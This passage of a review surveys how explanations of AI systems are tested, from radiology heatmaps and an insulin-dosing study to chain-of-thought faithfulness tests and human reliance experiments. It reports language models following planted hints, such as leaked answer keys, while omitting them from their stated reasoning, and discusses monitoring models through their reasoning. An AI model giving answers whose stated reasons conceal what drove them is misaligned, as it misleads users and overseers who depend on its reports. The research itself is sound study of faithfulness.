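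Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but in the preprint its overlap with the answer key was on average 27 per cent lower than the second radiologist group's, and its hit rate was 29 per cent lower. It did worst on lung lesions, and generally did worse on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For medical devices such as tubes, the model's predictions were excellent (an AUROC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time.

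Low overlap may occur because the heatmap misrepresents the model, or because the model relies on the wrong part of the image and the heatmap shows this accurately. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which was the cause.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second cause with an imaginary network that detects fractures from the "R" or "L" marking the side of the body on an X-ray, much like the network that recognises pneumonia from a hospital's label. An explanation method that highlights random bits of bone sometimes hits a fracture by chance, so it scores better than one that correctly highlights the letter.

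Their own system comes close to separating the two causes. It cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores to make its prediction. A map of the scores therefore shows exactly how much each square contributed to the prediction, though not what within a square produced its score. The system's predictions were about as accurate as those of an ordinary network with the same core, but the brightest point of its map fell inside the radiologists' outline only 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.4 per cent for a radiologist.

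That gap is unlikely to come from an unfaithful map. Some of it may come from the size of the squares, which can extend beyond a small lesion, but some must come from the model using different evidence. When the model wrongly reported a collapsed lung in one patient, its map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. Radiologists would mark the map as wrong, but it revealed a shortcut that the hospital needs to know about.

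Radiologists' outlines can also differ from good evidence because of convention. Radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a network may need only the edges to judge its size. Both approaches are sensible, but the network's map will get a poor overlap score.

### Medical constraints in an insulin system

The insulin-dosing system by He and colleagues shows what can happen when developers use agreement with doctors as the target as well as the test. Its explanations use an extension of Shapley values that also credits pairs of factors. As in LIME, software fits a regression to the model's outputs for altered copies of a patient's record. The researchers added penalties to this regression, so that it minimises

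mismatch with the model's outputs + Σ λₖ × (violation of medical constraint k)

where λₖ sets how strongly constraint k counts. One constraint discourages explanations in which a fall in blood sugar raises the insulin dose. Others cover changes in medication, missing records, which blood sugar readings are relevant, and how blood sugar and earlier insulin doses interact. Doctors reviewed the explanations and engineers revised the constraints until the doctors were satisfied.

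Three endocrinologists then rated explanations for 40 cases without knowing which version they were reading. An item counted as fully correct if most of them accepted the factor and the direction and size of its effect.

| Share of items rated correct | Original | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Factor | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Factor and direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Factor, direction and size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

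Given the blinding, the constrained explanations probably did make more medical sense. However, the paper's main text reports no score for how well either version matches the dosing model, although its introduction mentions fidelity metrics as a way to assess explanations. The closest evidence is a test of how much each factor matters to the model across all patients. Earlier insulin doses were influential, in general agreement with the explanations, but the test did not measure whether the constraints made individual explanations more or less faithful.

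The constraints changed the explanations without changing the model. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the dose the model recommended, which makes no medical sense. In the constrained version, it raised the dose. If the model really did lower the dose, the original explanation was accurate and the constrained one hid a dangerous fault.

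The lender's table shows how this can happen. Suppose credit experts insist that a missed payment must count for at least as much as a short address history. If the software treats this as a strict rule and gives all eight kinds of customer equal weight in the fit, it assigns 22.5 points to each of these two flags, instead of 5 to the missed payment and 40 to the short address history. The explanation looks sensible and still adds up to 60 for the customer with all three flags. But it implies a score of 32.5 for a customer whose only flag is a short address history, whereas the model scores her at 50 and refuses her.

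Adding a penalty cannot improve the regression's fit to the copies it uses. It could improve the explanation if the original estimates were noisy and the model follows the medical rule. The researchers could test this by making new altered copies of each record and checking whether the explanation with or without the penalty better predicts the model's doses. Their test found that shuffled explanations affected clinicians' decisions, but this does not show which version is more accurate.

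The paper has the same problem when it compares its method with others. The importance SHAP gave to age had no significant relationship with the patient's age, and the paper counts this against SHAP because age should matter medically. But the dosing model may make little use of age, in which case SHAP was right.

### Tests of the metrics and recent benchmarks

Researchers have also tested the metrics themselves. An early example is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), which, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found that tests that alter the input rank explanation methods inconsistently. A more practical approach is to check whether a metric gives higher scores to explanations that are useful for a known task. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) trains a model with a planted cue and compares the results of its own faithfulness tests with how well each explanation method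 reveals the cue. A smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients scored better on the tests than the ordinary one, and the paper describes that version as the most promising for finding the cue. A planted cue is a narrow basis for trusting a metric, but it at least connects the score to a fault that someone would want to find.

Recent results on the radiologists' outlines from Saporta and colleagues show how much the choice of score still matters. Wienholt and colleagues compared two versions of their own map with three older methods applied to an ordinary network.

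| | Hit rate | IoU, including the model's mistakes | IoU, correct detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, raw scores | 0.485 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled scores | 0.471 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.052 | 0.227 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.049 | 0.215 |

MedicalPatchNet has the best hit rate, but it comes last on overlap when the researchers count only correct detections. They consider the middle column more relevant to clinics because it penalises maps that highlight something when the finding is absent. The comparison also varies both the explanation method and the network, since the older methods explain a different network.

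Scores vary even more between tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (February 2026) reported a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 lung scans. *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* (September 2026) reported mean IoUs below 0.10 for Grad-CAM and two related methods on 384 X-rays with tumours. The studies used different images, models and annotations, so the gap does not show that Grad-CAM is more faithful on lung scans.

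In the bone study, the network that classified X-rays best had by far the worst heatmaps. After the researchers applied a brightness threshold, its heatmaps overlapped with the tumour in about 24 per cent of cases, compared with 78 to 87 per cent for the other two networks. The best classifier may have found useful evidence outside the tumour or learned a shortcut, or these heatmap methods may not suit its design. The researchers note that overlap does not establish faithfulness. Hiding the tumour and running the network again would help show whether it had relied on the tumour.

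## Testing the reasons that language models give for their answers

A language model explains its answer in text, such as "I recommend a scan because the pain began suddenly", so there is no highlighted region to compare with a radiologist's outline. The model produces this explanation in the same way as the answer, by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. No part of the program records what led to the answer and prints that record. The explanation can therefore misstate what led to the answer, and the answer itself can also be wrong.

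### Reasons written before and after the answer

If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the stated reasons cannot have influenced the answer. They may still be accurate, because the model can draw on some of the same internal calculations when it writes them, but the procedure does not guarantee that they are.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then calculates its answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to predict whether a model would use a hint in the question. Software that examined the model's internal activity before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*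 (2026) reports that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

Users may not see this reasoning. In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 30 models. The newer Anthropic models and all the OpenAI and Google models showed only a summary of their reasoning. Users may therefore see a summary and a justification in the final reply, either of which can omit part of the full reasoning.

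### Adding a hint to the question

The hint test checks whether a model's reasoning acknowledges something that demonstrably changed its answer:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Calculate the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

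Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to the prompt, such as a suggested answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention these features.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models that, unlike those above, were specially trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint with questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The hints included the user's own opinion, a black square beside one option and code that appeared to reveal the expected answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

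Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found that they acknowledged hints much more often. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost double its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed since the first test, but part of the difference probably comes from who judged whether the model had acknowledged the hint.

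Young graded the same reasoning in two ways. In the first, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each text depended on the hint. In the second, Young searched the texts for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining texts to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
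|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The letter that an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest acknowledgement rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model may write that a professor favours option B and then argue for B as if it had reached that answer independently. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, while the stricter judge may not. The two methods measure different things, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how acknowledgement was defined.

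The Redwood tests support the same conclusion. They also produced a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 than Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported, 75 per cent rather than 39, but the rate came close to the original when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, judged the same texts. No human had labelled the texts, so nobody knows which judge was right, and the rise should not be read as progress.

All 30 models in the Redwood tests followed some wrong hints. This contradicts Anthropic's 2025 report that hint tests had become uninformative because its newer models rarely followed hints. Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more than any other Claude model tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often but rarely acknowledged them, although the judge could see only summaries of their reasoning.

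Every model acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer on a second try without the hint's help, so they have nothing to acknowledge. Excluding the questions where this happened left a gap of 19 points. This makes it harder to catch wrong reasons by looking for wrong answers, because models omit the hint more often when the answer is right.

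In one medical question from these tests, an 87-year-old woman with a dangerous complication of diabetes understands her situation, shows no sign of depression and refuses insulin. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning concludes many times that the hospital should respect her refusal. It also mentions that some code in the prompt gives the answer as B, which is to seek a court-appointed guardian. The final reply recommends the guardian, citing her isolation and the irreversibility of her decision. It does not mention the code, so a doctor who read only the reply would see a respectable argument for overriding a competent patient without learning that the prompt contained an answer.

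This pattern may be common. Young used a simple keyword search and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Real cues are often less obvious than these hints, and may reach the model through a file or an email. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and counted how often the models' reasoning included a stated decision to tailor the answer to them. For all 15, such statements were less common when the information came from a software tool than when the same words were in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. The statements were also less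 common when the models had to infer the preference from raw material, such as browsing history, than when they were given a summary of it. Both of these conditions would apply to a medical assistant that searches a patient's records, since it would use a tool and work from raw material.

A model's score on the hint test measures its past performance, so a user can't tell from the score whether a particular explanation is accurate. But she can run a small version of the test on her own question. For example, a doctor who wrote "I suspect pneumonia" can delete those words and ask again several times. If the answers change and the original explanation did not mention her suspicion, the explanation left out something that influenced the answer.

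### Changing a fact in the question

The counterfactual test works on ordinary questions, with no planted hint. The tester changes one fact in a question, measures how the model's answers change, and compares that change with how often the model's explanations mention the fact.

Suppose a model advises on a 55-year-old woman with chest tightness and slightly raised blood pressure. The tester asks the question 100 times, then changes one fact at a time and asks each new version 100 times.

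| Version of the question | "See a heart specialist" | "Treat for anxiety" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 60 |
| The patient is a man | 80 | 20 |
| The tightness comes only at rest, not on exertion | 10 | 90 |
| Blood pressure is normal | 42 | 58 |

Suppose 95 per cent of the explanations cite the pattern of tightness as a reason, 60 per cent cite blood pressure and 2 per cent cite the patient's sex. The explanations are right about the tightness, but they often cite blood pressure, which hardly affects the model's answers, and almost never mention the patient's sex, which affects them most.

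Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this comparison into a score. They measure the effect of a change by

Σ over answers y of P(y | changed) × ln[ P(y | changed) / P(y | original) ]

which is zero if the answers stay the same and grows as they diverge. If a fact has several possible alternatives, they take the average over all of them. In the example, the effects are 0.33 for sex, 0.23 for the tightness and 0.001 for blood pressure. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and the rates at which the explanations mention each fact. Here it is about −0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match.

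A second language model lists the facts in each question and writes changed versions of it. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version and improved their estimates by pooling information from similar facts across questions.

In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a man of 54 or a woman of 26 was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

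They also tested three models on 30 medical licensing exam questions about patients, removing facts rather than changing them. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models, since the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude. The models are also old, so we can learn more from the results about the method than about current systems.

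One question was about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused hospital meals. Her being alert and oriented on arrival influenced Claude's answers most (an effect of 0.32), but its explanations never gave this as a reason. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Citing the vital signs is a clearer error than leaving out her mental state, because few doctors would list a normal mental state among their reasons either.

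The score also treats all omissions alike, though an employer would presumably worry more about concealed social bias than about an unexplained refusal to choose. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 had the highest score of the three models, 0.75, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o lost points mainly because its explanations left out that the mention of someone's identity had made it decline to choose.

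Unlike the hint test, this method can examine the exact question a user asked, but it describes the model's answers to that question only as a group. In the chest-pain example, the model recommends anxiety treatment 60 times for the woman and 20 times for the man, so at least 40 of the 60 recommendations depended on her sex. Nobody can tell whether the recommendation she received was one of them. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also mislead when facts are related, because a model may infer a patient's sex from her other details even when the question omits it.

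Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use counterfactuals differently. They show an explanation to other language models, which then predict how the first model will answer a similar question. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they close 9 of the 30 percentage points between the original accuracy and a perfect result, so the score is 30 per cent. The team took its questions from real datasets on topics such as heart disease, diabetes and income, so the changed cases were realistic. All 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

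Much of this benefit comes from the argument in the explanation rather than from the model's self-knowledge, because a sensible argument for an answer helps to predict similar answers, whoever wrote it. When the team replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 2 to 4 points, from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent. This drop is still evidence that models know something about their own decisions that an outsider doesn't.

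Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five models predicting the next answer got it wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

### Cutting and altering the written reasoning

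A third group of tests keeps the question the same and changes the model's reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues developed several tests of this kind. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed.

Suppose a model calculates a child's dose by writing that the child weighs 20 kg, that the drug requires 15 mg per kg, and that the dose is therefore 300 mg. A tester changes the 300 to 200 and lets the model finish. If it recommends 200 mg, it took the figure from its written reasoning. If it recommends 300 mg, it may never have needed the written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The test counts such a correction as unfaithful, even though it is good behaviour.

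Models often reach the same answer despite such changes, as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports from several experiments, though Lanham and colleagues found that this varies a lot between tasks. The position of the change also matters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment in which corrupting a step had no effect if the step came more than 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text.

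If a model's answer gets worse when testers reword its stated reasons without changing their meaning, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

These tests and the hint test can give conflicting results. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave hints to three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the resulting explanations were unfaithful by the hint test. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had affected answers even though it omitted the hint.

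They also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.10 without the hint. If the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept, the probability rises to 0.25, so the direct effect is 0.15. If the hint is deleted but the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence is kept, the probability is 0.55, which is 0.45 above the original 0.10, so the indirect effect is 0.45. In the experiments with a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

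*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that a hint often nudges a model's reasoning as the model writes it, rather than leading the model to decide first and make up an excuse afterwards. The reasoning can then cause the answer and still explain it poorly. For example, if a prompt says that a professor favors B, that opinion can tilt the reasoning towards B, and the reasoning can lead the model to answer B without mentioning the professor.

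Of the tests described here, only editing tests alter the reasoning a model wrote before a particular answer, so they can show whether that answer depended on it. They cannot show what the reasoning left out, and they don't work on reasons written after the answer. They also require access to the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model from an edited version, which users of the leading commercial models generally don't have.

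### Disputes over what the tests measure

Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint is not the same as making a false statement, and suggest that many explanations that fail the hint test are merely incomplete. A model's calculation involves a vast number of small influences, and any readable account of it has to leave most of them out.

To support this, the researchers sampled many explanations per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90 per cent at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B, one of the small models. It stayed low for the two other models and barely rose for hints in metadata. Even the best result is little reassurance to a user, who usually gets one explanation. If each explanation had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would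 still mention it 89 per cent of the time. The language model that judged the explanations was also unreliable, recognising only 31 per cent of the real acknowledgements. The researchers repeated the editing tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

The objection is right about the word "unfaithful", but the omission can still do harm. It would make no difference to the woman with chest tightness whether her explanation was false or incomplete if, either way, she did not learn that a man would have seen a specialist.

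Another objection, made by Parcalabescu and Frank, is that these tests measure consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other without examining how it works internally. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) accepts that the tests can be seen this way and proposes training models to pass them. Consistency may be enough for a patient or a loan applicant, who wants to know whether a different fact would have changed the answer, but not for a developer who needs to predict what the model will do in situations unlike the tested ones. Training on the tests would also make a good score weaker evidence, as with heatmaps optimised for their insertion score.

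The most hopeful argument is that models may need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats this reasoning as a scratchpad rather than the model's description of its own thinking. A model can use a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan a long series of steps without notes. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, concludes from its experiments that the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* likewise reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

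This offers less reassurance about everyday advice. A model can probably recommend a common drug or refuse a loan without any written reasoning, so the reasons it writes beside such advice could be almost anything. The range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is also growing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do far more of them than earlier models. OpenAI's tests also suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful in some situations than that of a previous model.

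Davies and Bearman recommend using hint tests, editing tests and rewording tests together, because each detects a different failure. As of October 2026, none of the three leading developers had published results from all three kinds of test. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some measures of faithfulness, but not the same ones, and Google DeepMind had not systematically reported any in its safety reports. A hospital that wanted to compare explanations from these developers' models would have to run the tests itself, and it could run only some of them without access to the models' full reasoning.

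## Testing explanations with people

Developers often choose between explanation methods by their deletion or overlap scores, assuming that a better score means people will understand the model better or make better decisions. Experiments test this assumption by measuring either how well people predict the model's output or how well they make decisions with its help, and the two measures can give different results.

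### Forward simulation

In forward simulation, people use a model's explanations to predict its output for a case. Someone who understands a model should anticipate its mistakes as well as its correct answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, where the task is to predict what the model will do when someone changes a case it has already explained. Mayne and colleagues ran this second kind of test.

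Suppose a new employee has read dozens of the lender's letters that give missed payments as the reason for refusal, and must predict the model's decision for each of the eight kinds of customer. If she predicts a refusal whenever there is a missed payment, she gets four of the eight right, which is no better than chance. A colleague who has read letters that cite address history gets all eight right. Forward simulation can therefore expose a false reason that customers' defaults would never reveal.

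An explanation can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. If every refusal came with a red heatmap and every approval with a blue one, people could predict perfectly from the color without learning anything about the model. Testers have to hide the explanations during the test or make sure they don't reveal the output.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models stood in for people and predicted how another model would respond to altered inputs, with or without that model's explanation. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A wrong explanation can therefore be worse than none for a capable reader, at least when the reader is a language model.

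### Heatmaps that are 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct

Baer and colleagues designed their forward simulation test so that people had to rely mainly on the heatmap. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw jagged lines of 200 points. In each line, the researchers hid a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) among random bumps of similar size. The heatmap showed which stretch determined the class, but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

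Each person predicted the simulated AI's decision for 20 lines with feedback, then for 20 without. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted stretch sideways so that it only partly covered the true one.

| Heatmap correctness | People | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
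| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy fell by 6.6 points after the first reduction in correctness, but the result was inconclusive, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between fully correct and 70 per cent correct explanations, accuracy clearly fell, by 14.6 points (7.0 to 22.2). When correctness dropped from 70 to 55 per cent, accuracy fell by only another 1.9 points, and the data rule out a further loss of ten points, the margin the researchers had set in advance.

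The researchers interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent. They may be right, but the similar results at 70 and 55 per cent are weak evidence for it. People with 70 per cent correct heatmaps were only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. On an easier task, going from 70 to 55 per cent correct heatmaps might matter a good deal.

Fully correct heatmaps helped some people a lot and others hardly at all. Twenty-three of the 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the lines correctly, while many stayed near chance. Nobody got above 75 per cent with the two least correct kinds of heatmap.

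Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 people could say that the AI looked for local peaks and valleys. Of the 23 people who predicted well, 11 named a different rule or none. Some may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others focused on the format. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and not the line underneath it.

Every group had a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. Adding a group without heatmaps would probably not have shown this either, because the researchers had made the peaks and valleys hard to find unaided, and that group would presumably have scored close to 50 per cent too. A study can detect harm only if people do reasonably well without the explanation.

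A developer also can't tell from the experiment how much a better deletion score would help, because nobody knows what deletion score corresponds to a heatmap that is 85 per cent correct.

### Whether methods with better scores help people more

Two earlier studies started from real explanation methods and looked for a link between their computed scores and how well people did.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a forward simulation experiment with 1,150 people on three image tasks. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, one told apart two families of leaves, and one often confused two species of fox. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. Some groups saw heatmaps explaining the model's answers while studying.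 One group saw no explanations, and another saw heatmaps from a program that highlights eye-catching areas without using the model. The table gives participants' average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the paper's results.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
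| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Real heatmaps helped people a lot in discovering that a model relied on the background, but did not help with the foxes. Deletion scores did not predict how useful a method would be. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. The comparison covered six methods that also differ in sharpness and detail, so it cannot show that faithfulness is useless, but it is some evidence against choosing a method by its deletion score.

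Colin and colleagues found that visual similarity between the highlighted parts of the two classes better predicted failure. A heatmap over a fox's ear shows which part of the image the model used, but not whether it used the ear's length, shape or colour. Participants in the experiment with lines had the same difficulty because, even with a correct heatmap, they had to discover the peaks and valleys themselves.

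The paper also says its results with unrelated heatmaps suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Comparing wrong explanations with no explanation is the right test, but the evidence is thin. People shown unrelated heatmaps scored 3.0 points below people shown no explanation on one task, 1.6 above on another and 3.8 below on the third. Each group had about 30 people, and the paper does not report any of these differences as significant.

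In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to decide whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the AI's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or three similar pictures. The overlap between a heatmap and the object barely predicted whether people answered correctly, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. On everyday photographs, people shown heatmaps from a program that ignored the classifier were right about as often as people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps (72.1 against 72.6 per cent).

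People can judge whether a photograph shows a cauldron without understanding the model, so they could succeed even with a bad heatmap. The heatmap's overlap with the object also doesn't directly measure its faithfulness to the model.

On photographs of dog breeds, people who saw similar pictures as an explanation got 57.2 per cent right, significantly less than the 61.7 per cent scored by people who saw only the AI's label and confidence. People who saw one type of heatmap also did significantly worse. In this sample, however, the AI was wrong on two-thirds of the images, some of which the researchers had altered to fool it. When the researchers weighted the unaltered images by how often each kind occurs in the original data, people who saw similar pictures did best, at 82.9 per cent. The same explanation can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on how often the AI is wrong in the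 study's sample.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that the usual metrics for counterfactual explanations were only weakly related to people's judgements of their quality, and that combining several metrics did not reliably strengthen the relationship.

### Two measures of reliance

Overall accuracy can hide what an explanation does to people's use of advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that require people to answer alone, see the advice and answer again:

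relative AI reliance = cases where a wrong first answer became right after right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = cases where a right first answer survived wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both should be as high as possible. Suppose one group of loan officers makes 200 decisions with advice alone, and a similar group makes 200 with advice and an explanation. The advice is right 70 per cent of the time.

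| First answer | Advice | Decisions | Right in the end, advice only | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance rises from 50 to 70 per cent (20/40 to 28/40), while relative self-reliance falls from 70 to 50 per cent (14/20 to 10/20). Accuracy rises from 67 to 69 per cent, so someone who looked only at accuracy would consider the explanation a modest success and miss that officers had become much worse at resisting bad advice.

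Many studies count how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice. With advice alone, that happens here in 46 of 60 cases, but in 40 of those the officer had already made the same mistake, so the advice did not mislead anyone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start.

Because of that choice, the two measures can leave out harm caused by wrong explanations. Suppose a nonsensical explanation makes officers abandon 10 of the 100 decisions on which they and the AI were both right. Accuracy would drop by five percentage points, but neither measure would change. Researchers should report these cases separately.

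The measures also score decisions in hindsight, unlike the comparison with an ideal decision-maker in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. If an officer follows advice that is right nine times in ten, her decision counts as a failure whenever the advice is wrong, even if nothing in the file could have warned her.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent (p = .05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent (p = .54), and the paper concludes that people had not simply become more compliant. That conclusion is too confident, because the test result is also compatible with a drop in self-reliance of about ten points.

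Explanations that used examples did lower people's resistance to wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw them had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanations, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of 1.0 to 24.6 per cent. They were also more likely to accept correct advice than people who saw explanations based on features.

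Researchers have not settled on a common vocabulary for describing how people rely on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 10 used relative AI reliance, 9 used relative self-reliance, and 13 reported over-reliance separately. A person who abandons their own wrong answer for the AI's correct one shows "correct AI reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

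### When prediction tasks and questionnaires mislead

Forward simulation is a proxy task, meaning it replaces the decision people have to make with something easier to study. It also forces them to read the explanation, which a busy loan officer may not do.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of task. A simulated AI judged whether photographed meals were above a certain fat content and was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help.

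| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy overall | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |

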